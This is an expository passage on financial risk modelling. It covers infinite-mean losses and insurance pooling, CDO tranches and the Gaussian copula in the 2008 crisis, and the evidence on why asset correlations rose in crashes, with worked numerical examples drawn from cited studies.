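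Symmetric distributions allow gains as well as losses, which makes them a poor model of catastrophe claims. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved their result for Pareto losses, which are always positive. The argument for two losses is short. Suppose two insurers face independent losses, each of which exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1, so that α = 1. They agree to split the total equally. Each then bears at least x whenever either original loss reaches 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance of that is

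2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²

This probability is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. At x = 10 it is 10.2%, compared with 10% for an insurer that keeps its own loss. Including pairs of moderate losses that add up to 20 raises the total probability to 11.5%.

The penalty is small at α = 1, where sharing between two insurers raises the 0.5% VaR from 200 to 203, but it is much larger for heavier tails. At α = 0.5, sharing roughly doubles VaR. Expected shortfall, which corrected VaR's odd ranking of two risks in an earlier example, can't be used to compare the two arrangements here because it is infinite with or without pooling. If the two losses were always equal, sharing them would change nothing, so for these insurers perfect dependence is better than independence.

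Independent losses with finite means cannot produce such a penalty at every level. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, show that when losses have finite means, the VaR of the total can be at least as large as the sum of the separate VaRs at every level only if the losses are perfectly dependent, in which case the VaR of the total equals that sum. They also extend the infinite-mean result to independent Pareto losses with different values of α, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

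An infinite mean does not by itself make pooling harmful at every level. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that two losses can have the same tail behaviour while pooling is harmful at every level for only one of them, because the result also depends on the smaller losses. In one process they construct, with claims arriving at random times, the general penalty fails over a short period but holds over any sufficiently long one. An insurer's choice between annual and ten-year contracts could therefore affect whether pooling helps.

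Caps on losses matter more in practice. A capped loss has a finite mean, so pooling cannot be worse at every level, but it can still be worse over a wide range. Ibragimov and Johan Walden found in 2007 that diversification still increases the spread of symmetric infinite-mean losses after they are capped, if the cap is high enough. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, extend the Pareto result to bounded losses and to some positively dependent ones. They also point out that the effect is welcome for profits. An investor in research projects with infinite-mean Pareto returns should spread the money widely, whatever their attitude to risk.

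### The nondiversification trap

When losses are capped, a small pool can be worse than no pool while a large one is much better. Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Walden based a 2009 model of catastrophe insurance on this pattern. In their "nondiversification trap", insurers stay out of a market even though together they have enough capital to share the risk safely. The trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, meaning an insurer can lose no more than its capital.

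A simplified example shows the mechanism, using a large fixed loss in place of a heavy tail. Each insurer can write one earthquake policy, which pays out 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. Claims on different policies are independent. Each insurer has capital of 10, shares all claims equally with the others in the market, and will enter only if its chance of insolvency is at most 0.5%.

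| Insurers in the market | Each insurer's share of one claim | Chance of insolvency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 4.9% |
| 9 | 11.1 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1 | Below 0.000001% |

In a market of nine or fewer insurers, a single claim bankrupts everyone, so each additional insurer only increases the risk of failure. With 20 or more, the insurers can absorb at least two claims and all of them meet the target. Once 100 insurers are in the market, none has a reason to leave, but no insurer will be the first to enter an empty market, because it would face twice the risk it accepts. Both situations are stable, so the market could stay empty indefinitely even though the insurers would be better off in the full one.

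Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden see a role here for a central agency that ensures enough insurers take part. A government could also reinsure the highest losses. Kousky and Cooke describe several proposals of this kind for the United States, one of which is based on the government's greater ability to spread losses over time. Coordinating insurers' entry works in the example because the policies are independent and no claim exceeds 100. If one earthquake triggered every policy, each of the 100 insurers would owe 100 at once, and all would fail.

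## Mortgage pools, tranches and the Gaussian copula

In the decade before 2008, American banks turned pools of risky mortgages into bonds that credit-rating agencies considered almost free of risk. Whether a bond deserved its rating depended on how many borrowers would default and how many would default at the same time.

### How tranches absorb losses

Securitisation is the sale of claims on a pool of loans. A bank transfers the loans to a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which issues bonds to investors and pays them from the borrowers' repayments. The bank then no longer has to hold capital against the loans it has sold, and it can lend the proceeds of the sale.

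If all the investors had equal claims, their bonds would on average be as risky as the loans. Issuers instead divide the claims into tranches, each of which loses money only after the tranches below it are exhausted. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical structure. The equity tranche bears losses up to 5% of the pool, the mezzanine tranche the next 15%, and the senior tranche, worth 80% of the pool, bears the rest. Bonds like these, backed by loans or other debts, are called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

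Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate the benefit of tranching with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pay $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if neither bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both do. If defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time and the senior tranche 1%. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10% of the time, so the senior tranche is no safer than a single bond. With three independent bonds, the three tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, so two of the three $1 tranches are safer than a single bond.

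Issuers could repeat the process with the tranches that were hard to sell. Two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds can form a new pool with a senior claim that fails only if both tranches fail. If all the bonds are independent, the probability of this is 0.19², or 3.6%. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, estimated that 0.19% of corporate bonds rated AAA, the top grade, default within ten years, as do 7.26% of those rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. Fitch fits ten grades into that range, so a small error in a default probability can change a rating. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

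### Li's model of default times

To rate a tranche, an agency needs the joint distribution of defaults across the pool, whereas it can rate one company's bond without considering what happens to other companies. Li (1999) proposed a way to construct this distribution in *On Default Correlation*, which appeared in a journal in 2000.

David Li, who had trained as an actuary, modelled the time until each borrower defaults, much as a life insurer models the time until each customer dies. If surviving borrowers default at a constant annual rate h, the probability that a borrower defaults by year t is 1 − e^(−ht). Li estimated these rates from the extra yield that investors demand on a company's bonds. He then linked the default times with a copula, mainly the Gaussian copula, and took its correlation from CreditMetrics, an existing credit-risk model that already used the same copula implicitly.

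In one of his examples, five companies each have a default rate of 10% a year, and a contract pays $1 when the first company defaults, if that happens within two years. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies default independently and 16 cents if they all default together. Higher correlation makes it less likely that any company defaults but more likely that many do, so it helps the holders of an equity tranche and hurts the holders of a senior one.

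Banks generally used the model with one or more common factors. In the one-factor form, a single factor Z, such as the state of the economy, affects every borrower:

Xᵢ = √r·Z + √(1 − r)·eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the value of borrower i's assets and eᵢ is that borrower's own luck. Z and all the eᵢ are independent standard normal variables, and r is the correlation between any two borrowers' asset values. Borrower i defaults if Xᵢ falls below a threshold, which is set so that this happens with probability p. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645. By the end of 2004, Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's had all added the Gaussian copula to their rating software.

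### A worked example

Suppose a very large pool contains equal loans, and lenders recover nothing after a default. The senior tranche loses money if more than 20% of the loans default. For any given Z, defaults are independent, and in a large pool the borrowers' own luck averages out. The share of loans that default is therefore

share = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r·Z) / √(1 − r)]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 5% and r = 0.1, the share is 4% when Z is 0 and 14% when Z is −2. It passes 20% when Z falls below −2.68, which has a probability of 0.4%. With r = 0.3, Z only has to fall below −1.72, which has a probability of 4.3%.

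| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default probability | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 10% default probability | 6.3% | 14.6% |

An analyst who uses a correlation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.3 still predicts the pool's average loss correctly, at 5%, but misjudges how the tranches share it. The senior tranche then looks more than 11 times as safe as it is. An analyst who uses a default probability of 5% when the true value is 10% gets the average loss wrong as well, and the senior tranche looks 17 times as safe as it is. If these are ten-year probabilities, the tranche is one grade below AAA on Fitch's scale when both inputs take their lower values, BBB− when one takes its higher value, and below investment grade when both do.

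The correlations in the table are between asset values. When p = 5%, values of r of 0.1 and 0.3 correspond to correlations between defaults of only about 0.03 and 0.10, which are easier to overlook.

If 25% of the loans default in a crash, it is hard to tell whether the assumed default probability was too low, the assumed correlation was too low, or Z was very bad. A larger pool does not help, because all its loans share the same Z, so even a million mortgages in one national housing slump provide only one observation of Z.

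### How errors grow in tranches of tranches

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recover half its value if it does. In each pool, a junior tranche bears losses up to 6%, a mezzanine tranche bears losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche bears the rest. A CDO-squared then pools the 40 mezzanine tranches and divides them at the same points. Under these assumptions, the original mezzanine tranches earn a BBB− rating, but the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared earns AAA.

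Raising the default probability from 5% to 10% lowers the expected payoff of the original junior tranche by 55%, the mezzanine by 8% and the senior by 0.01%. The AAA-rated mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared loses half of its expected payoff and falls below the lowest rating on the scale. Even a rise to 7.5%, which leaves the underlying bonds in the BB range, lowers this tranche from AAA to the BBB range.

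When Coval and colleagues raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60, the same tranche loses 25% of its expected payoff. They describe 0.20 as the correlation between pairs of bonds, but in the one-factor model that would give the original mezzanine tranche about a 9% chance of a loss, not the 2.07% they report. Their results fit a correlation of 0.20 between each bond and the common factor, which makes the correlation between two bonds 0.20², or 0.04. The change to 0.60 would then raise the correlation between bonds from 0.04 to 0.36, a ninefold error rather than a threefold one. Their results for default probabilities don't depend on such a large change.

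They also assume that defaults in different pools are independent, which makes the CDO-squared look safer than it is. Suppose 100 pools like the one in the worked example, with p = 5% and r = 0.1, each contribute a thin slice that fails when more than 10% of the pool's loans default. Each slice has an 8.7% chance of failing. A senior tranche of the new pool loses money if more than 20 of the 100 slices fail. If each pool has its own Z, this happens about 0.01% of the time. If all the pools share one Z, the slices fail together, and the senior tranche loses money 8.7% of the time. Grouping strengthened the correlation between flood claims in the same way.

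CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities were effectively CDO-squareds, because those securities were usually tranches already. Their pools often contained mortgages from similar places and years. According to Moody's, structured assets backed 2.6% of CDOs by value in 1998 and 55% in 2006. In *A device for being able to book P&L*, a sociological study of these models' users, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of mortgage. It used the same figure for companies in one industry, even though a pool of thousands of mortgages has already averaged out most of its borrowers' individual misfortunes, while a company can still fail because of its own bad management.

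Ratings also do not reflect the economic conditions in which a bond is likely to default. In the worked example's safest case, the senior tranche has a 0.4% chance of a loss. A single corporate bond with the same chance of default and the same r would default about 3% of the time in the worst 1% of economic conditions. The tranche would lose money 37% of the time in those conditions and never otherwise. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should demand a much higher yield for such a tranche than for an ordinary bond with the same rating, and that buyers of senior tranches did not get it.

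### Downgrades, losses and AIG

In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debts, and 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Coval and colleagues take these figures from a 2008 report by the Bank for International Settlements, and add that 27 of 30 such tranches underwritten by Merrill Lynch in 2007 fell from AAA to below investment grade.

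Market prices had collapsed too, so investors faced losses as well as downgrades. An index of 20 BBB-rated securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. MacKenzie and Spears cite losses on mortgage CDOs of $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer American International Group (AIG), $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS.

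AIG nearly went bankrupt because of these CDOs even though the tranches it had insured had not defaulted. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps, which compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults, in return for a regular premium. According to Donnelly and Embrechts, the swaps covered $527 billion of debt at the end of 2007. About $78 billion of this was in CDOs backed by a mixture of mortgages and other loans. AIG had mostly insured their "super-senior" tranches, which rank above AAA, and it told investors that it was unlikely to have to pay even in a severe recession. In March 2009, its main regulator confirmed that AIG had still suffered no credit losses on super-senior tranches.

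The swaps also required AIG to hand over cash or other collateral when the insured tranches lost market value or when its own credit rating fell. The table shows how much collateral AIG had posted, in billions of dollars.

| Date | For swaps on mixed CDOs | For all swaps |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2007 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| End of March 2008 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| End of June 2008 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| End of September 2008 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

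At the start of July 2008, AIG had $17.6 billion in cash and similar assets. But its insurance companies were also short of money. They had lent securities to banks in return for cash and invested most of the cash in AAA-rated mortgage securities. In the second half of September, when those investments were hard to sell, the banks asked AIG to return about $24 billion. A cut in AIG's credit rating required it to post more than $20 billion of extra collateral. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve authorised a loan of up to $85 billion to prevent a disorderly failure.

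Insurers use the term accumulation for this build-up of exposure to a single cause across policies or parts of the business. AIG had recognised the danger in subprime lending and decided by 2005 to stop insuring new CDOs with subprime exposure, but it kept the swaps it had already sold. Until 2007, it did not model the risk that collateral payments would drain its cash. A better copula for defaults would not have captured that risk, because falling prices and AIG's own downgrade triggered the payments.

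### The charge against the formula

*The formula that killed Wall Street*, a magazine article by Salmon (2009), made Li's model the best-known suspected cause of the crisis. Salmon argues that the model reduced complicated dependence to one constant number, which gave managers confidence in securities they did not understand. He also says that users estimated the number from a period of rising house prices, so it was far too low when prices fell. In his account, banks ignored warnings because they were making too much money, including repeated warnings from the finance professor Darrell Duffie that the model was unsuitable for valuation or risk management.

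Li used market data for each company's default rate, but he took his correlations from CreditMetrics. Salmon is mistaken in saying that Li inferred them from the prices of credit default swaps, a market less than ten years old. Rating agencies had little data on the correlation between mortgage securities and relied largely on judgement. They estimated default probabilities from historical records, which for subprime mortgages began only in the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spears note that these records covered almost continuous growth in house prices and one fairly mild recession. Salmon's complaint about the data is therefore sound, but it applies more clearly to the default probabilities than to the correlations.

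Donnelly and Embrechts call it preposterous to blame one man or one model for the 2008 crisis. They accept that the model was too simple and list three defects. It makes clusters of defaults too rare, because the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. It needs a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool, although all the tranches depend on the same loans. It also leaves out the economic causes of default, so it is of little use for testing what would happen if house prices fell. They consider this last defect very important. Many people in the industry believed that house prices could only rise, and firms pushed out risk managers who disagreed.

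Specialists knew about these defects. In *Credit Models and the Crisis*, Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti (2009) cite warnings they published in 2006 and a conference, "Life after Copulas", that Merrill Lynch hosted in London that year. A pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairwise correlations, and the standard method replaced them all with one number. Brigo and colleagues had also found that CDO prices before the crisis implied a real chance of whole groups of companies defaulting together. They built such models and so have a reason to defend their profession, but the dates of their warnings are on record.

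These warnings mostly concerned CDOs of corporate debt. For CDOs of mortgages, Brigo and colleagues blame the data more than the models. They saw sale documents for one huge pool in which the type of property was unknown for more than 2% of the mortgages.

### Why people kept using it

MacKenzie and Spears conducted eight interviews with financial modellers before the crisis. Five of the modellers gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of them were critical of it. The sample is small, but hindsight cannot have influenced their opinions.

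Bank modellers kept using the copula because of how their employers calculated profits and bonuses. If accountants accepted a trader's valuation of a ten-year deal, the trader could record all the expected profit at once and earn a bonus on it that year. Accountants and risk controllers judged valuations against the standard model. A trader with a better model would therefore have appeared to be taking unhedged risks, and might have lost money for years before others accepted it. Even J.P. Morgan, whose staff had developed the market's standard version of the Gaussian copula, adopted it internally only after everyone else had.

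The trading desks that used the model for corporate debt lost a great deal, but not enough to bring down a global bank. One interviewee spoke of losses of about $1 billion. The losses of $22 billion or more came from mortgage CDOs. Other departments usually handled these, and they did much less modelling of their own and relied on the rating agencies. The agencies split the work between two groups. One rated the mortgage securities, and the other fed those ratings into a model designed for corporate debt.

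Issuers learned to exploit this. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's rating software, and two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually indicate high risk, so issuers who selected for yield would tend to pick the riskier securities within each rating. The agencies' default probabilities would then have been too low for these pools, even if they were right on average for each rating.

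### Tail dependence against bad inputs

Donnelly and Embrechts argue that many firms would have avoided AAA tranches if they had also tested them with a t, Clayton or Gumbel copula. The Gumbel copula would not have helped if applied directly to default times, because it links late defaults, and the danger is that many borrowers default early. The t copula supports their argument better. With ν = 4, it changes the chances in the worked example as follows.

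| Inputs | Gaussian copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% default probability, r = 0.1 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 5% default probability, r = 0.3 | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| 10% default probability, r = 0.1 | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| 10% default probability, r = 0.3 | 14.6% | 16.6% |

In the first row, the choice of copula matters about as much as doubling the default probability. In the last row it matters little, because the inputs already make heavy losses common. The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence was therefore a serious defect for anyone who assumed a low correlation, though the same model with a higher correlation would have shown a similar risk of heavy losses.

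Neither remedy helps much when the data are misleading. Suppose the true values are p = 5% and r = 0.3, which give the senior tranche a 4.3% chance of a loss, but all the records come from periods when Z was above zero. Only about 0.9% of loans default in such periods. An analyst who uses that rate and the correct correlation would calculate a 0.13% chance of a loss, which is low enough for an AAA rating on Fitch's scale. With the same records, the t copula gives about 1%, which is too high for an AAA rating but still only about a quarter of the true risk.

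Lending standards also fell, and the historical records did not reflect the change. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, and more borrowers had large debts relative to the value of their homes or little proof of income. A bank that kept none of a pool's equity tranche had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Because many lenders relaxed their standards in the same years, default rates rose in many pools at once.

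Some of the crucial assumptions were also commercially convenient. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, and the main agencies advised issuers on designing the products they rated. Kai Gilkes, who had worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for a fall in house prices, they would never have rated a single mortgage-backed CDO. A copula with tail dependence would have shrunk the AAA tranches that issuers wanted to sell, so an agency that adopted one alone would probably have lost business to its rivals.

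## Why markets fell together in 2008

Losses on mortgage tranches explain why AIG and several large banks were in trouble in 2008, but not why share prices fell in almost every country, including many whose banks owned few American mortgages. Investors who had spread their money across countries and types of asset lost much more than they had expected from the correlations of calmer years. The shocks were unusually large, many investors owned the same assets, and those who had borrowed to buy them often had to sell at the same time.

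### Correlations in crashes and in rallies

In *When Diversification Fails*, Page and Panariello (2018) measured how closely American shares moved with those of other developed countries between January 1970 and June 2017. The correlation was +87% in the worst 1% of months for American shares and −17% in the best 1%. Foreign shares therefore offset American ones mainly when American shares were doing well and investors didn't need the protection.

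The record covers 570 months, so fewer than six make up the worst 1%. To avoid relying on so few, Page and Panariello gave every month some weight. The worst month gets the most weight, and the weight halves with each further 1% of months. The weighted data hold about as much information as 16 equally weighted months. On a rough calculation, the 95% range is 0.66 to 0.95 for the crash correlation and −0.61 to 0.36 for the rally correlation. The ranges are wide but do not overlap.

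Page and Panariello found the same asymmetry for small and large companies, emerging-market shares, property, corporate bonds and hedge funds. For corporate bonds, they explain it with the economist Robert Merton's 1974 model. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and debts of 80. If its assets fall to 90, shareholders bear the whole loss and bondholders still expect full repayment. If its assets fall from 80 to 70, shareholders have already lost everything, so bondholders bear the loss. A bond therefore barely responds to the company's fortunes in good times but behaves more like a share as default approaches.

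Many hedge funds earn a steady income in most months and lose heavily in a few, because their strategies resemble selling insurance against a crash. All seven styles of hedge fund that Page and Panariello examined were more correlated with American shares in crashes than in rallies, even the "market-neutral" funds, which aim to avoid exposure to the market. Mortgage-backed securities had seemed to be an exception in a study that Page co-wrote using data up to February 2008, but they moved with the other risky assets in the last quarter of that year.

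Private equity and directly owned property look safer than they are for a different reason. Valuers update their estimates slowly, so a reported quarterly return is an average of the true returns over several quarters. Averaging hides the volatility of these assets and much of their correlation with shares.

Page and Panariello also cite a study by Martin Leibowitz and Anthony Bova, who examined a portfolio of American, international and emerging-market shares, American bonds and listed property companies. The portfolio's equity beta, the percentage by which it tends to move when American shares move by 1%, rose from 0.65 to 0.95 during the crisis. The portfolio did 9 percentage points worse than one with 60% in American shares and 40% in American bonds. American shares lost 37% in 2008, so an extra 0.30 of beta would add about 11 percentage points to the loss, enough to account for the shortfall.

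### Did emerging markets help?

Correlations between national stock markets had been rising for decades before the crisis. In *Is the Potential for International Diversification Disappearing?*, Christoffersen, Errunza and colleagues (2012) fitted a version of the t copula in which correlations can change over time and markets can be more closely linked in crashes than in booms. For 16 developed markets, the average correlation between two countries' weekly returns rose from about 0.2 in the mid-1970s to about 0.8 in 2009. For emerging markets, it rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 in the early 1990s to more than 0.5.

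Tail dependence also rose in both groups, but it was still very low between emerging markets at the end of the period. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this is because emerging markets have frequent financial crises, many of which affect only one country. They conclude that these markets still offer substantial diversification, especially in large downturns.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with 2008, when MSCI's emerging-market index lost more than half its value and its developed-market index lost about 40%. This is partly because Christoffersen and colleagues average the tail dependence of pairs of countries, whereas investors usually buy a fund that covers many countries. Grouping countries strengthens the dependence, as it does with flood claims. If all emerging markets have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, two funds that each hold eight markets,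 with no markets in common, have a correlation of 0.89.

### Assets that still diversified

US government bonds (Treasuries) did rise as shares fell in 2008. When shares fall sharply, investors usually move money into government bonds for safety, which raises bond prices. Page and Panariello found that Treasuries moved in the opposite direction to American shares in the worst months for shares and in the same direction in the best months, which is what investors want.

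Garcia and Tsafack (2009) reached a compatible result in *Dependence Structure and Extreme Comovements in International Equity and Bond Markets*, using data from the United States, Canada, France and Germany. Their model switches between a normal state and one in which joint crashes are more likely than joint booms. In both states, shares in different countries depended strongly on each other, as did bonds, but shares and bonds depended only weakly on each other, even within one country. Buying a different type of asset therefore gave more protection than buying the same type abroad.

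Treasuries protect investors against a recession or a panic much better than against inflation. Shares and bonds are both claims on future payments, so an unexpected rise in interest rates lowers the present value of both. Page and Panariello found that shares could also fall in the worst months for Treasuries. They also cite evidence that shares and bonds mostly moved together in the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation was a major cause of market volatility.

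The same thing happened in 2022, when central banks raised interest rates quickly to reduce inflation. The table compares that year with 2008, using the annual returns of the S&P 500 share index and Bloomberg's index of Treasuries.

| Year | American shares | Treasuries | 60% shares, 40% Treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −37.0% | +13.7% | −16.7% |
| 2022 | −18.1% | −12.5% | −15.9% |

Shares fell only half as far in 2022 as in 2008, but the mixed portfolio lost almost as much because Treasuries added to the loss. In 2008, Treasuries had offset a quarter of the loss on shares.

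In early 2020, Treasuries briefly failed to protect investors against falling shares, for another reason. Between 19 February and 23 March, the S&P 500 fell by 34% and the yield on ten-year Treasuries roughly halved, so their price rose. But from 9 to 18 March, while shares were still falling, the yield rose from about 0.5% to 1.2%, which cost holders of ten-year bonds roughly 6%. Investors needed cash and sold Treasuries because they were among the easiest assets to sell. Prices recovered after the Federal Reserve began buying Treasuries, more than $1 trillion of them in about a month. Investors who could wait until late March had the usual protection, but those who had to raise money in the middle of the month, perhaps to pay lenders or policyholders, had less.

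Some trading strategies also did well in crashes. Momentum strategies buy assets that have been rising and sell those that have been falling, so they tend to reduce their holdings of risky assets during a long decline. Page and Panariello found that two such strategies, one in currencies and one across several types of asset, had much lower correlations with American shares in crashes than in rallies. The currency carry trade was less helpful. Investors using it borrow in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and invest in one with high rates. Its returns are only weakly related to the stock market in calm times, but in a panic investors sell the riskier currency and buy back the safer one, so the trade loses money along with shares.

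### How volatility raises correlation

A measured correlation can rise even when the link between two markets has not changed. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, raised this objection to studies of earlier crises.

Suppose market Y moves 0.4% for every 1% move in market X and also has movements independent of X. In calm periods, X and Y each have a variance of 1. X accounts for 0.4² × 1 = 0.16 of Y's variance, and the independent movements account for the other 0.84. In this model, the correlation is the square root of X's share of Y's variance, √0.16, or 0.40.

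In a crisis, the variance of X quadruples. X now contributes 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 to the variance of Y, which rises to 0.64 + 0.84 = 1.48. The correlation is √(0.64/1.48), or 0.66, although Y still moves by 0.4% for every 1% move in X. In general, if the correlation is ρ in calm periods and the variance of X rises by a proportion δ (3 when it quadruples), the correlation in the crisis is

ρ × √[(1 + δ) / (1 + δρ²)]

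Forbes and Rigobon use "contagion" to mean a strengthening of the link between markets, which is narrower than one loss causing another. They tested for it in the Hong Kong stock market crash of October 1997 by comparing correlations in the month that began on 17 October with those since January 1996. The uncorrected correlation between Hong Kong and Belgium, for instance, rose from 0.14 in the stable period to 0.71 in the crisis month. The usual test showed that the link with Hong Kong had strengthened significantly for 15 of the 27 other markets, but after they corrected for volatility, this was true only of Italy. With the same correction, their tests on the American crash of 1987 and the Mexican crisis of 1994 also found almost no evidence of contagion.

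The lack of significant increases in these tests is weak evidence that the links between markets stayed the same, because a single month of data gives very imprecise estimates. Hong Kong's corrected correlation with Belgium rose from 0.15 to 0.37, but the second figure has a standard error of 0.25. Across all 27 markets, the average corrected correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.32.

The correction also works only "under certain assumptions", as Forbes and Rigobon (2002) acknowledge, and a general crisis may violate them. X must affect Y without Y affecting X, and no unobserved shock can hit both. The variance of Y's own movements must also stay constant. If it quadruples along with X's variance, the measured correlation stays at 0.40, but the formula wrongly lowers it to 0.21. The correction can therefore hide a real strengthening of the link as well as remove a false one.

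An investor who holds both markets loses the same amount whichever explanation is right. In the example, an equal split between X and Y has a standard deviation 16% below the average of the two markets in calm periods, but only 8% below it in the crisis. The explanation matters more for prediction, because an investor can reliably estimate crisis correlations from calm-period data and an assumed rise in volatility only if the links between the markets are stable.

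### Was the link itself stronger?

Page and Panariello answered part of the objection with a simulation. For each pair of assets, they generated returns from a joint normal distribution with the same means, volatilities and overall correlation as the real data, then calculated correlations in the extremes in the same way. Under a joint normal distribution, the correlation falls towards both extremes. The worst months cover only a narrow range of returns on the first asset, so other influences on the second asset matter relatively more. If the overall correlation is 0.6, the correlation within the worst 1% of months is about 0.23. In the real data, however, the correlation between American and foreign shares rose in the worst months.

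The difference in correlation between crashes and rallies is even harder to explain by selection, because a joint normal distribution is symmetric. An unchanged link between markets could still produce some of the difference if returns vary more among the worst months than among the best. American shares lost over 20% in October 1987 alone, and a few falls of that size raise the correlation just as higher variance does.

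During the crisis, shares rose together as well as fell together. Münnix and Schäfer (2011), in *A Copula Approach on the Dynamics of Statistical Dependencies*, studied hourly and other intraday returns on 428 large American companies from 2007 to 2010. On average, extreme returns on two shares coincided more often than a Gaussian copula with the same correlation implies. Between October 2008 and April 2009, the link was stronger for large rises than for large falls. This fits a volatile common factor that moved all shares up and down together from hour to hour, but not the idea that only bad news connects markets. The asymmetry that Page and Panariello found in monthly returns may therefore not hold over shorter periods.

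Bekaert, Ehrmann and colleagues (2014), in *The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion*, tested for contagion in the 2008 crisis with a method that avoids the volatility bias. They divided the shares of 55 countries into 415 portfolios, each covering one industry in one country, and estimated how strongly each portfolio responded to the American market, to financial companies worldwide and to its own national market. They then predicted how far each portfolio would have fallen in the crisis if these exposures had not changed, and counted any additional joint movement as contagion.

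Bekaert and colleagues found that exposure to the American market and to the global financial sector increased only slightly, so much of the worldwide fall was a normal response to extremely large shocks. Exposure to the national market rose by 50% on average, meaning that companies within each country became more closely tied to one another. The effect was strongest in countries with high political risk, high unemployment, or large budget and current-account deficits. They interpret this as a "wake-up call", in which a crisis in one place prompts investors to re-examine weaknesses elsewhere that they had ignored.

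Financially integrated countries experienced less contagion from the American market than others did, so close financial ties to the rest of the world do not explain the pattern. Government guarantees of bank debts and deposits reduced exposure to all three factors. Since governments introduced these guarantees during the crisis, the result suggests that policy can weaken dependence between markets even after a collapse has begun.

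The large shocks also had economic causes. *International Equity Markets Interdependence* (Bua and Trecroci, 2017) found that long periods of high stock market volatility always coincided with economic slowdowns. A recession lowers expected profits in many industries at once, so share prices would fall together even if no investor had any debts.

### Forced selling

Debt makes the fall larger. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of loans. Its lenders let it hold assets worth at most ten times its equity. If prices fall by 2%, its assets are worth 98 and its equity is 8, so it may hold only 80. It must sell assets worth 18, nine times its loss. An investor without debt would not have to sell anything.

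If many funds are in this position, their sales push prices down further. Each 1% fall makes them sell about 9% of their holdings. Suppose that selling 1% of their holdings lowers the price by k%. Each 1% fall then causes a further fall of 9k%, which causes another, and the total fall is about 1/(1 − 9k) times the initial one. If k is 0.05, an initial fall of 2% grows to 3.6%, and if k is 0.08, it grows to about 7%. If k is above about 0.11, the selling continues until buyers with their own money step in or the funds have nothing left to sell.

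Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modelled this "loss spiral" and a second one that begins with the lenders. When prices become volatile, lenders often ask for more security. If they lower the limit from ten times equity to eight, the fund in the example must sell 34 instead of 18. Its sales make prices more volatile, which gives lenders a reason to lower the limit again.

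A fund that needs cash sells whatever it can, so forced selling can make prices fall together even for assets that have nothing in common except their owners. Bekaert and colleagues cite a study of the 2008 crisis by Harald Hau and Sandy Lai, which found that shares did much worse if they belonged to funds that had lost heavily on bank shares. Fund ownership in itself does not seem to have been the problem, because shares with a high proportion of fund ownership did relatively well.

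Funding problems may also explain why the diversified portfolio that Leibowitz and Bova studied came to behave so much like the stock market. *Betting Against Beta* (2013) presents a model in which the betas of all assets move closer to 1 when the availability of funding becomes more uncertain, and the data support this prediction. Assets that investors bought for their low beta then lose some of that advantage, but high betas fall, so the mechanism does not make every asset riskier.

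August 2007 is an unusually clear case because the quantitative hedge funds that lost money had tried to remove their exposure to the market. They used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against others that looked expensive. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* simulated a simple version of this strategy that bought each day's worst performers and bet against the best. It lost about 7% between 7 and 9 August and regained most of this on 10 August. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall in the market did not cause the loss.

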